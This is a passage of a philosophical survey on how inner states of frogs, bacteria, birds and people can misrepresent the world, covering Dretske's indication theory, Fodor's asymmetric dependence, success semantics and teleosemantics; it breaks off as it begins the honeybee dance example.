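# Whether an Agent's Internal States Can Be True or False from Its Own Perspective

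## What it means for an inner state to be true or false for its owner

A frog will snap at a small lead pellet tossed in front of it, as it would at a passing fly. Philosophers of mind use this as a standard example of misrepresentation, because a state in the frog's nervous system represents the pellet as food when it isn't. An observer who has seen the pellet can say that the state is false, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also false for the frog, and about what that would mean. Their disagreement is part of a larger inquiry, which took its present form around 1980, into how a physical state inside an animal, a person or a machine can be about something in the world, and how it can be wrong.

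The biology behind the example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), which describes recordings from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve as objects moved in front of its eye. One group of fibres fired when a small object entered its patch of the visual field, but not when the straight edge of a large dark object crossed it. The paper also reports that frogs choose food by size and movement alone. A frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, but will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. A pellet of the right size and speed can therefore set off the same events in the frog's eye and brain as a fly does, causing the frog to strike at it with its tongue.

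Philosophers describe the case in four terms. The representation, or vehicle, is the physical inner state that carries content, here a pattern of neural firing. Its content is what it represents as being the case, for instance that there is food in front of the frog. (The content of the frog's state is disputed. If it is only that something small and dark is moving, the state was true of the pellet. This section uses "food here" for now.) The truth condition is how the world must be for the content to be true, so in this case there must be food in front of the frog. Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content is false. Whether a state is true or false thus depends on both its content and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains this with the belief that today is sunny. Whether that belief is true depends on the weather,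 but also on its being a belief about sunshine. If its content had been that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false.

An earlier version of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds the target, the thing a representation is aimed at on a given occasion. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is a state of the person's brain, the content is "cat", the target is the paper, and the misrepresentation is the mismatch between target and content. The target is outside the person's head. The frog's optic nerve may fire in just the same way for a pellet as for a fly, so it is hard to see how the difference could matter to the frog.

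### Three ways for a frog to go hungry

An inner state can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned. When a frog mistakes a pellet for food, its eye and brain are working normally, but the state they produce is false.

Suppose instead that an injury has cut the frog's optic nerve. A fly passes, no signal reaches the brain, and the frog sits still. A mechanism has broken, but no state is false because no state arose. The Stanford entry's example of such a malfunction is a damaged pineal gland, which can no longer secrete melatonin although that is still its function, and nobody would call the gland mistaken. Damage can also produce false states, as when a diseased retina fires with nothing in view and the frog snaps at empty air, but the damage and the falsehood are still separate facts about the animal.

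In the remaining case, the state is true and the action fails anyway. The frog's state represents that food is present, and the frog snaps at a real fly, but a nearby crow eats the frog. The state was still true, at least if its truth condition concerns only food. A false state can also lead to a meal, as when a frog lunges at a pellet and catches the fly behind it. So we can't tell from an empty stomach alone which of the three things happened, or conclude from a full one that the frog's state was true.

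Recent work on "biological mistakes" draws a related distinction. Oderberg's *What is Life?* treats mistakes, mere failures and malfunctions as separate phenomena, and *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), illustrates the first two with a rock. An animal hit on the head by a rock has suffered a mere failure, whereas an animal that tries to eat one has made a mistake, because a mistake is something an organism does. Swallowing the pellet is clearly a mistake by that standard. But the same concept applies to the actions of enzymes, and it leaves open whether any inner state of the organism had a truth condition. A theory of misrepresentation needs the further claim that some inner state did.

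### Whose error a thermometer's error is

A thermometer on a sunlit wall reads 31 degrees while the air in the shade is at 22. People call the reading wrong, but the liquid has risen exactly as far as the heat of the bulb has driven it. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's terms, which Feser (2010) summarises with the example of expanding metal, such an expansion is a natural sign of a rise in temperature, and a natural sign simply goes along with its cause. The error arises when someone uses the reading to judge the air temperature. Someone who wanted to know how hot the bulb gets on that wall could use the same reading and be right.

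*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a vending machine that enters a certain state, Q, when it accepts an American quarter. A metal slug of the right kind also puts it into Q, which its owners count as an error. If the machine is shipped to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 without any adjustment, because mints in the United States struck them from the same stock as American quarters, with the same weight, thickness and diameter. Once the local soft-drink company has chosen the machine to detect balboas, accepting a balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is an error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. The machine was a detector of quarters only because that was what its designers, owners and users wanted from it.

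Some content is derived, meaning that it is borrowed from other contentful states. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987), whose title is the philosophers' term for aboutness, gives the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people made it for their own use. If a computer that answers typed questions replaced the printed volumes, its content would still be derived from the people who ask the questions. Original content, if there is any, is content that a state has without borrowing it in this way.

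Not every state can get its content from an interpreter. If the frog's state is about food only because a zoologist takes it that way, then the zoologist's thought about the frog needs a content too, and a further interpreter would have to provide it, and so on without end. Showing that the zoologist's way of talking is a good one doesn't solve this problem. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks when it is worth treating a thing as if it had beliefs. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different inputs, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those cases, so talking about what the animal wants and thinks shows what they have in common, which a physiological description would miss. This is a sensible rule for interpreters, but an animal could satisfy it even if its states had content only because interpreters assigned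 it.

A theory therefore has to identify facts about the frog, its surroundings and its past that determine that the state has content, rather than being mere firing, and which content it has. Those facts can't include anyone's thoughts or purposes. The Stanford entry sets the same requirement for theories that appeal to biological functions, because functions that depended on thoughts or purposes would bring back what the theory was meant to explain.

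Dennett thinks that no theory will find original content. He argues that natural selection produced human beings in much the way that engineers produced the vending machine, so human thoughts have their content on the same terms as state Q. Where the evidence about a function supports two readings, he thinks no further fact decides between them. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, defends the opposite view. He argues that once a system is in a particular environment, there are facts about which outside conditions its inner states vary with, which things its outputs act on, and what it has evolved or learned to do. On his account, a content made up of such facts is a real property of the system, whether or not anyone observes it. Dennett's argument is stronger against the claim that contents are precise than against the claim that they are independent of any interpreter.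 He grants that natural selection represents nothing, so a content that came from selection would be derived in his sense but would not depend on an interpreter.

### Three senses of "its own perspective"

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post about interpreting neural networks, has a handy phrase for the demand. A false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents only by way of its readers, whereas a theory of original content is after a state that misrepresents "by its own lights". The phrase is attractive partly because it is vague. To say that a state is true or false from the agent's own perspective can mean any of the following:

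1. The state has a truth condition that no interpreter assigns to it.
2. The agent can register that the state is false, however fallibly, and registering it changes what the agent does.
3. The agent understands that it can be wrong.

A state can have a truth condition that no one assigned to it, yet its owner may be unable to detect when it is false. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) gives an example from human vision. Perhaps nothing in the world has the colours that objects appear to have. If so, colour experiences are false in the same way every time. A tomato still looks red on a second look, and picking the red ones still yields ripe ones. Someone might come to suspect the error by studying physics, but a creature that had only its experiences and the results of acting on them would have no reason to. Mendelovici uses this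 possibility against theories, such as Dretske's, that tie content to what a state reliably tracks. Even for those who reject that argument or think colours are real, the example shows that a state could be false for a lifetime without its owner finding any sign of it. Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher, considers a theory that leaves the agent in this position inadequate, and requires that the system itself be able to detect error.

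An agent can register an error without understanding what an error is. Biochemists describe an enzyme that selects amino acids for building proteins and corrects its own errors, so that in living cells only about one in 3,000 gets through. Dennett reports the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg's observation that the enzyme does not recognise the error as an error. A sceptic may reply, fairly it seems, that the enzyme has no content either, and so had no falsehood to register. A rat is a better example. It runs to the left arm of a maze, where it expects food, finds none, and goes right on the next trial. If the rat had a state that placed food on the left, the empty arm was evidence against that state, and the rat revised it. An animal can do all this without ever having had a thought about its own thoughts.

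According to *awareness of belief*, an essay on what it takes to know that people have beliefs, understanding that a belief is false means realising that one should not hold it and appreciating that one could hold others instead. *A Tale of Two Froggies* (2020) begins with a character who achieves this understanding, the ugly duckling, who wrongly believed he was a duckling and lived happily once he realised his error. It then turns to the philosophers' frog, whose story is much simpler.

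These senses are easy to confuse. Dretske once wrote that computers have no access to the meaning of the symbols they manipulate. Dennett objects that this confuses whether a state means something to a system with whether the system is in a position to know that it does. His counterexample is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest, surely without any idea why. Most theories of content exclude understanding from the start, on the ground that grasping a meaning is a sophisticated mental state that presupposes simpler states with meaning.

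### Why error became the test

Naturalising content means explaining it in terms of things that are not already mental or meaningful. On Shea's fairly strict formulation, the account must connect content, in an illuminating way, with non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative properties, and it must be compatible with the principle that any difference in content requires some physical difference. The account need not reduce content to physics, just as biology can be a science without reducing its own properties to physics.

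Perhaps the firing in the frog is about flies because flies cause it. The Stanford entry gives the crudest version of this causal theory, in which an inner state of type R means that an F is present just in case the presence of an F is what causes every R. Its counterexample is Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Cats usually cause her type of state, but this time a fox caused it, so by the theory's own rule the state cannot mean "cat". At best it means "cat or small fox", which is true when she sees a small fox. Any other animal that fooled Joan would be added to the list in the same way. The disjunction problem is that a state that means whatever causes it is never false. The frog's state would likewise mean "fly or pellet", since flies and pellets both cause it.

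Looser, statistical versions of the view that representing is carrying information also fail to account for misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal sight to a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer, at least at first, reaches to the left for things that are on the right. Both people's inner states depend equally on what is in front of them, so they carry the same amount of information about it. If representing were only carrying information, there would be no ground for saying that one of the two had misrepresented where things are.

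However closely a theory ties inner states to the world, it can therefore still leave out content, because a state that nothing could make false does not represent the world as being one way rather than another. Dennett's mock motto for the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pressed the disjunction problem hardest, was "No representation without misrepresentation". Physical causes are not in themselves right or wrong. Since both a fly and a pellet make the frog snap, the theorist has to find something in nature that makes the frog's inner state true of the fly and false of the pellet.

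## Dretske's account of states that indicate the world, 1981 to 1990

Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, whether or not anyone notices. In the 1980s, Dretske tried to explain content in terms of natural signs like these, and he called the relation indication. It is a promising starting point because it doesn't require an interpreter, but it doesn't allow for error, since smoke does not indicate fire if there was no fire. Dretske proposed several ways of getting from indication to a state that can be false, and objections to each led him to the next.

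### Indication and its probabilities

Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines the relation in terms of probability. As he restates it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that a thing is F when the probability that it is F, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1. The probability given the receiver's knowledge alone must be lower, or the signal would add nothing. But knowledge already has content, so a theory meant to explain content can't rely on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Dretske had to remove the receiver's knowledge from the definition before he could build on it. In the simpler form, an inner state N indicates a condition F only if P(F given N) = 1. For example, a fuel gauge indicates that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading,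 it is certain that there is some.

Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. First, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, and so carry both pieces of information. But if the two properties are independent, the probability that the ball is both red and large is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is a large red ball. Second, Dretske holds that a copy of a copy should still carry the original information, which he calls the xerox principle, yet two links at 0.91 each can bring the probability at the far end below 0.9. Third, if someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability of red is 0.94, but nobody can know on that basis that the ball is red.

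Dretske argues that his definition can apply even though few things in nature are certain, because the probabilities it uses take some background facts for granted. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but engineers who call the instrument reliable leave that possibility out of the calculation. Dretske calls these fixed background facts channel conditions, and he admits that the choice of them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This may be harmless in a theory of knowledge. It is more worrying in a theory of content, because if someone has to choose which possibilities to ignore, content again depends on an interpreter.

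The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about its own room but not about an equally warm room next door, because only a change in its own room would change the reading.

Nothing that meets this definition can be false, because if N indicates F and N occurs, then F is the case. Dretske accepts this, and remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But a belief can be false, so its content can't simply be the information it carries.

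A signal also carries more information than should count as its content. Whatever indicates that a figure is square also indicates that it is a rectangle, and a ringing doorbell indicates that someone has pressed the button. According to Cohen's *Information and Content*, Dretske's 1981 rule counted as content only the most specific piece of information, the one not nested in any other. Cohen points out that the rule fails when two conditions guarantee each other by law, because each is then nested in the other and the rule excludes both.

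### The disjunction problem in numbers

Suppose the frog's state N occurs 100 times, 90 times with a fly in front of it and 10 times with a pellet, and these proportions reflect a stable environment rather than luck. Then P(fly given N) = 0.9, so N does not indicate a fly. But P(fly or pellet given N) = 1, so N does indicate "fly or pellet". If a state's content is what it indicates, N is true on all 100 occasions and the frog made no errors.

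Lowering the threshold to 0.9 doesn't help. N would then indicate a fly, but it would still indicate "fly or pellet", and with a higher probability. A disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts, so choosing the condition N indicates best will never favor "fly" over "fly or pellet". The content can be "fly" only if there is some reason besides the probabilities to pass over a condition that N indicates better.

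In 1981 Dretske used learning to explain how an internal state can be false. He started from the example of a map, where blue ink means water, even when it is misplaced, because mapmakers gave it the function of carrying information about water. He suggested that neural structures get such functions when a child learns a concept. Adults show the child birds and other things, with feedback, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because that structure has occurred without the information it was developed to carry.

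The training also narrows the content somewhat. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so the child might have learned "contains oxygen" instead of "water". Dretske proposes testing the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen. A child who doesn't call these "water" was responding to other properties of the samples.

Fodor attacked this proposal in 1984, objecting that learning has no clear end because people go on correcting their use of a concept for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* presents another of his objections. A learner trained on dogs meets a fox just after the training ends. The fox sets off the "dog" state, which Dretske wants to call an error. But the same fox would have set off the same state a day earlier, during the training, so the learner seems to have acquired "dog or fox" just as much as "dog". Adding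 that the teacher meant "dog" would help, but it would make the content depend on the teacher's thoughts. Cohen adds that the proposal doesn't account for error in innate states, and reports the philosopher Barry Loewer's example of a child who learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. The word still means the animal, although it carried information only about pictures during the learning period.

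### North or oxygen-poor water

In a 1986 paper, Dretske turned from learning to functions. A faulty doorbell may ring when nobody is at the door, but in one sense its ringing still means that somebody is there, because indicating this is its function. People gave the doorbell that function, but Dretske needed functions that nobody assigns. As Feser explains, the most plausible source of these was biological need. Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, the state can occur when the condition it is supposed to indicate is absent. The proposal is an early form of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from biological or learned functions.

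Dretske tested the proposal on bacteria that carry tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. The earth's magnetic field lines slope into the ground, so a bacterium that swims along them ends up in the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* describes. The bacteria in Dretske's example find the water they need there, with little or no oxygen. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet nearby, the magnetosomes line up with it and the bacterium can swim upwards to its death. This seems to be an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake".

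Whether the bacterium near the bar magnet misrepresents anything depends on what its magnetosomes have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bacterium misrepresents where the sediment is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, and the bacterium died because the magnet's field didn't lead to the sediment. The history of selection doesn't settle which function they have. Magnetosomes led earlier bacteria to the sediment by lining up with the field, so selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field.

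The magnetic field turns the magnets and the oxygen does not, which favours the reading that they indicate north. In *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, DeLancey asks what use north would be to a bacterium, and observes that the magnetosomes help it by taking it away from oxygen-rich water. This is a good reason to say that they indicate oxygen-poor water, but it concerns what benefits the bacterium, not what its magnets indicate. Dretske concluded that, on his theory as it then stood, this was not a clear case of error.

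Hussain describes how real magnetic bacteria also respond to the concentration of oxygen, reversing their flagella to swim back when it falls too low. Dretske had already considered whether the difficulty arises only for a creature with a single detector, and saw that adding a second wouldn't remove it. Suppose that a bacterium could find the sediment either by its magnets or by a sensor for dim light. Its inner state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and that state would still be true when a bar magnet misled the bacterium.

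The same difficulty arises for human perception. When someone sees a chair across the room, their perceptual state represents the chair, not the light it reflects or the pattern of firing in the retina, although it indicates the chair only through these. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that there would be no fixed list of nearer signs for the state to be about. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The requirement also has a serious drawback, since it seems to deny determinate content to whatever an animal perceives by innate means, which may include everything a frog sees. Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988.

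### How reward recruits an indicator

Dretske's next book, *Explaining Behavior* (1988), addressed error and a second problem, which is how the content of a state could explain anything an animal does. The problem arises because, when neurons fire and a muscle contracts, electrical and chemical events fully explain the contraction, and they would cause it whatever the firing meant.

Dretske's answer distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that sets off an effect, and a structuring cause is whatever made that event produce that effect. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the reason moving the mouse has this effect.

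A young bird that has not yet learned to catch flies already has a state N in its brain that fires when a fly passes, but N has no particular influence on what the bird does. The bird pecks at many things, and its pecks usually bring food only when N is firing. Reward strengthens the connection between N and pecking until the firing of N is enough to produce a peck. Dretske calls this recruitment. N came to cause pecking because of what it indicated. If it had indicated falling leaves, pecking when it fired would not have brought food, and learning would not have given N control of the movement.

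From then on, each firing of N is the triggering cause of a peck. The fact that N indicated flies is the structuring cause, since it explains why N produces pecks at all. Recruitment also gives N the function of indicating flies, because learning made N cause pecking on account of its indicating them. N's content is therefore "there is a fly."

If a pellet then rolls past, N fires, the learned connection works as usual, and the bird pecks. N does not indicate a fly this time, but it still has the function of indicating one, so it is false even though no part of the bird has broken down. On this theory, a false state moves an animal just as effectively as a true one because the connection between N and the movement depends on what N indicated in the past, not on whether N is true now.

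This is a clear improvement on the child and the aeroplane. Food reinforces the bird's behaviour, so no teacher's intentions are involved, and what a state means helps explain behaviour. But the bird might have met the pellet during its training, just as the learner might have met the fox, and Dretske still has to explain why N would not then have meant "fly or pellet".

### Strict indication or weak

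Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, turns this difficulty into a dilemma about "indicate", which Dretske used in more than one sense. Indication during training might have to be perfect, with P(F given N) = 1, or only fairly reliable.

If N's indication has to be perfect during learning, its content is whatever N always accompanied while the bird was learning, which narrows the candidates a good deal. Error can occur only afterwards, when the bird meets something that was absent from its training environment. Buckner objects that animals make mistakes while they learn, that their surroundings are noisy and sometimes deceptive, and that a fairly good signal is often worth acting on. Skilled people also go on refining what they can recognise for decades, so no error-free period comes first. Requiring perfect indication also rules out a state that was false from the start,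 such as the colour experiences that Mendelovici describes.

If fairly reliable indication is enough instead, errors during training are no longer a problem, but N was a fairly reliable sign of many things at once during training. Buckner lists "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck" as candidates for a bird like this one, and it is hard to choose among them. With the numbers from the frog example, N fires 100 times during the bird's training, 90 times for flies and 10 times for pellets, and only the flies bring a reward. N then indicates a small dark speck with probability 1 and a fly with probability 0.9. If the content is the best-indicated condition, N means "speck" and firing for pellets was not an error.

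"Fly" matches the rewards better, since all the flies were rewarded and none of the pellets were. But N fired in the same way for both, so the bird could learn only that pecking was rewarded nine times in ten when N fired. A theorist can still choose "fly" or "food" because flies explain why pecking was rewarded. I think that is the right direction, but it gives up the idea that indication determines content, because content now depends on the benefit to the bird.

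Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, reaches a similar conclusion about *Explaining Behavior*. He argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation, but that parts of this failure are useful for developing a better theory.

### Cows, horses and a poison

Fodor's own solution, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, relies on how one causal connection depends on another, not on learning or functions. Let COW be a mental symbol that cows usually set off, and that a horse sometimes sets off on a dark night. Horses set off COW only because cows do. If cows stopped setting it off, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped, cows would still set it off. Fodor used this asymmetry to exclude "or horse on a dark night" from the symbol's content.

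He called this relation asymmetric dependence, and made it the basis of content. COW means cow if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. If anything else causes COW, that connection depends on the connection with cows, and the connection with cows does not depend on it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

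One attraction of this theory is that frequencies don't matter. COW could mean cow even if horses set it off nine times in ten, provided that horses did so only because cows could, and not the other way around. But the Stanford entry on causal theories lists serious objections. A microelectrode could presumably produce the same firing in the brain whether or not cows could, which violates the second condition. Cows also affect the brain only through how they look, sound or smell. If there were just one such route, the connection between cows and COW would depend on the connection between that appearance and COW, so the symbol would mean the appearance. A single route is unrealistic for people, but less so for a frog with a narrow detector for small moving things.

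Another question is why such a dependence should exist. The natural explanation, that people apply their cow symbol to horses they mistake for cows, assumes that the symbol already means cow, which is what Fodor set out to explain. According to the Stanford entry, neither his theory nor any of its rivals has won general agreement.

Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, objects that asymmetric dependence can occur where nothing represents anything. A transmitter molecule docks on a receptor at the surface of a cell and sets off activity inside, a response the cell has evolved to make. A poison similar enough in structure docks on the same receptor and sets off the same activity. Bickhard holds that the poison's ability to do this depends on the transmitter's, but not vice versa. Fodor's conditions therefore imply that the activity means "transmitter" and that the poison produces a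 false representation. Yet the poison has only interfered with how the cell functions, and there seems to be no reason to credit the cell with a belief about molecules.

A defender of Fodor could question whether this is the right kind of dependence. If the poison's effect depends on the transmitter's only because the receptor evolved to fit the transmitter, the dependence is historical, and the third condition excludes it. If it depends on the receptor's present shape, a change that blocked one molecule might also block the other, and the dependence would be mutual. Bickhard asserts the asymmetry without arguing for it, so the example is not decisive against Fodor. It may be a greater problem for Dretske's 1986 proposal, since the cell's response has an evolved function and normally accompanies the transmitter's release. His 1988 theory allows a better reply, because no reward recruited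 the response during the cell's lifetime.

Dretske's theory partly succeeds in giving states a truth condition that needs no interpreter. What a state indicated and how reward affected it are facts about the animal and its surroundings. On the weak reading, these facts do not determine a single content, and on the strict reading they do so only if training was free of error. The theory also gives the agent no way to register error. A bird that pecks at pellets and gets no food may peck less afterwards, but nothing in the theory makes the missing food a sign to the bird that N was false. Bickhard objects that an organism has no access to what its states indicate, and Buckner tries to ground content in the detection of error. Nor does Dretske's theory give the agent any understanding of error, since reward can recruit a state in an animal that has no idea it could be wrong.

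## Truth as the condition for successful use, from Ramsey in 1927 to Millikan and Papineau

Dretske began with what an animal's inner state indicates, and ended up also needing to know how the resulting action benefits the animal. Sixty years earlier, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had started with the benefit. In his half of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), he says we can mean by "the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous" only that it avoids them because of unpleasant experiences with that sort of caterpillar. On this view, the chicken's behaviour is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and useless if they aren't. Ramsey suggests that any actions that are useful if and only if p might be called a belief that p. The belief is then true if p, that is, if the actions are useful.

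The chicken will also turn away from a harmless caterpillar that looks the same as a poisonous one. If a belief's content depends on its causes, the content here may turn out to be "poisonous or harmless but similar". For Ramsey, the belief is false when the caterpillar is harmless, because the chicken has needlessly passed up a meal. He didn't develop the idea, and turned at once to beliefs that people express in words. But he remarked that these too matter because of their causes and especially their effects, since nobody would have a reason to want true beliefs if acting on them were no more satisfactory than acting on false ones.

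### Success semantics and the content of desires

In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) traces how later philosophers extended Ramsey's remark from chickens to human beliefs in general. The usual formulation comes from J. T. Whyte, who proposed in 1990 that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it prompts will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, if a belief leads someone who wants to eat to go to the fridge, and food being there is what guarantees that she will get something to eat, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

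One success isn't enough to make a belief true. Suppose the fridge is empty and she finds a sandwich on the counter on her way to it. She gets what she wanted, but her belief was false. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his 1993 book, the philosopher David Papineau handles such cases by requiring the truth condition to guarantee success for every belief of that type, whenever someone has it and whatever she wants at the time. The sandwich on the counter doesn't meet this requirement, because it won't help the next person who goes to a fridge for food.

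Papineau also raises a more serious problem. The principle explains the truth of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires, but desires have content too, so it explains one kind of content by assuming another. We could try to define what a desire is for in the same way, as the result that an action is bound to have if the beliefs behind it are true. Papineau compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns. His chapter describes a woman who keeps returning to a spot in a park and isn't sure why. She may want to see flowers and believe there are flowers there, or she may want a restful place and believe the spot is restful. On either account, she will get what she wants if her belief is true, so we can't use the principle to tell which is correct.

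Some philosophers have tried to say what a desire is for without mentioning beliefs. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that a desire is for whatever makes it go away, and Whyte took up the suggestion in 1991. Papineau replies that salted peanuts only increase the desire for them, and that people can stop wanting grapes because the grapes are out of reach. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives another counterexample, a glass of sour milk, which may end someone's desire for food without encouraging him to drink it again next time he is hungry. The account could therefore also require that whatever satisfies a desire reinforces the behaviour that led to it. But reinforcement doesn't always follow success. Papineau has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, and has not come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. He thinks we should expect this of creatures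 who can work out how to get what they want, since they don't need a new desire for each means that succeeds. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* also notes that one version of the account makes the fulfilment of desires depend on the truth of beliefs, which brings back the original circle.

### Actions that rest on many beliefs

Hardly any action depends on one belief alone. Someone who goes to fetch cookies may rely on beliefs about which cupboard holds them, which room the cupboard is in, and where that room is. If either of the last two beliefs is false, she may fail to get the cookies even though the first is true. Adding "provided that her other beliefs are true" would make the principle circular, because it was supposed to define truth.

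Papineau's solution is to find the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. The belief about the cookies also contributes to other actions, such as hiding them from a child, sending a guest to get one, or deciding not to buy more. Each action involves a different set of other beliefs and gives an equation: if all the beliefs in this set are true, this action will succeed. The solution assigns truth conditions to all her beliefs so that every equation holds. Her belief is about cookies in the cupboard because that condition, together with the truth conditions of the other beliefs involved each time, accounts for the success of all these actions. This seems a good answer if the contents of her desires are already known, but otherwise there are again too many unknowns.

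All her beliefs may be true, however, and the cupboard may still be locked. Robert Brandom and Simon Blackburn both used such unforeseen obstacles to argue against success semantics. Whyte replied that people also act on the belief that nothing stands in the way, and that in this case that belief was false. Nanay argues that this reply fails whichever way we understand the added belief. If people need it in order to be motivated, they often don't have it. Someone who tries the cupboard hasn't ruled out a lock; it is enough that she doesn't expect one, and people often attempt things they think will probably fail. If instead we define it as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, its truth guarantees success only by definition, and we learn nothing about the content of the belief about the cookies.

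Nanay concludes that the principle doesn't work for beliefs, and restricts it to simpler states he calls pragmatic representations, which are the immediate mental antecedents of action. To pick up an apple, a person needs a state that represents its distance, size and weight, or her hand will go to the wrong place with the wrong grip. Nanay uses a science museum exhibit to argue that such states aren't beliefs. A visitor puts on goggles that shift everything to the left and throws a ball at a basket. Her first throws miss, but after some practice they go in. When she takes off the goggles, she misses again until she readjusts. Her beliefs about where the basket is stay the same during this second round of practice, so whatever changed to correct her aim was not a belief.

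Nanay also weakens the guarantee of success. An accurate state only makes success more likely, since the apple might explode when the agent touches it. But it makes success more likely whatever else she believes, which removes the problem of many beliefs. To find the content of a state that guides grasping, we ask which conditions make grasping more likely to succeed, whatever the agent's other beliefs. Nanay excludes reaching as the action that fixes the content because it is only a part of grasping. He also excludes lifting, because someone with a wrong idea of how to lift apples could grasp one accurately and still drop it.

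González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that unforeseen obstacles defeat this version as well. The objection has some merit, because whether accuracy improves the odds of success depends on the circumstances. If an experimenter moves the apple whenever a hand heads straight for it, an accurate state makes a miss more likely. A defender of the theory therefore has to specify which circumstances count, without simply choosing those in which accurate states help. Nanay has also reduced the problem of desires without eliminating it, since he still has to explain what makes an arm movement an attempt to grasp. Without that explanation, nothing counts as the movement's success.

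### Function in place of satisfied desire

In 1984 Papineau and the philosopher Ruth Millikan each proposed a theory that explains both success and the relevant circumstances in terms of past selection. Success is whatever effect led selection to preserve the states or mechanisms in question, and the relevant circumstances are those in which they had that effect. Both theories belong to teleosemantics, as does Dretske's later work, but they give more weight to how an animal uses its inner states than to what those states indicate.

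They rely on etiological function, which is what earlier traits of the same type did that caused selection to preserve the type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, so only pumping is the heart's function. A trait may seldom perform its function. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason animals still produce sperm. A trait can also lose its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, penguins' flippers descend from limbs selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function, so some theorists count only recent selection.

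Papineau counts learning within one lifetime as a kind of selection, as well as genetic selection. If a pigeon keeps pressing a bar because pressing it has brought food, getting food is the function of the pressing. A mechanism can also give a function to something new that it produces. Millikan's example is the chameleon, whose skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before. That brown has the function of matching the branch underneath, because evolution selected the mechanism for matching whatever the animal was sitting on.

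Functions supply what the success principle lacked. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* holds that a desire is for the effect that led evolution or learning to preserve that desire. The woman in the park therefore wants whichever past effect of her visits has kept her desire going, whether or not she can tell what it was. Beliefs have the function of prompting actions that satisfy desires, and a belief's truth condition is the condition under which it will do so.

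Critics point to desires that can't have been selected for producing what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. One is the desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which presumably nobody had ever had before. The other is the desire for sunny weather, which does nothing to make the weather sunny. Papineau could reply that people build such desires from concepts that acquired their contents in simpler beliefs and desires. This is plausible for the iPhone, but nobody has yet worked out the reply in enough detail to show that it covers every case.

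### Deriving the truth condition of a bee's dance

Millikan's theory doesn't begin with desires, so it applies to animals that may not have any. She treats every representation as a message that a producer makes and a consumer uses to guide behaviour. Selection or learning has adapted the two to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that aim and shoot out the tongue. In honeybees, both are whole animals. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance, repeatedly running in a straight line while shaking her body. Other bees follow the dance, and the direction and distance they then fly depend on the direction and length of her run.

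Millikan's theory gives the dance a truth condition in four steps:

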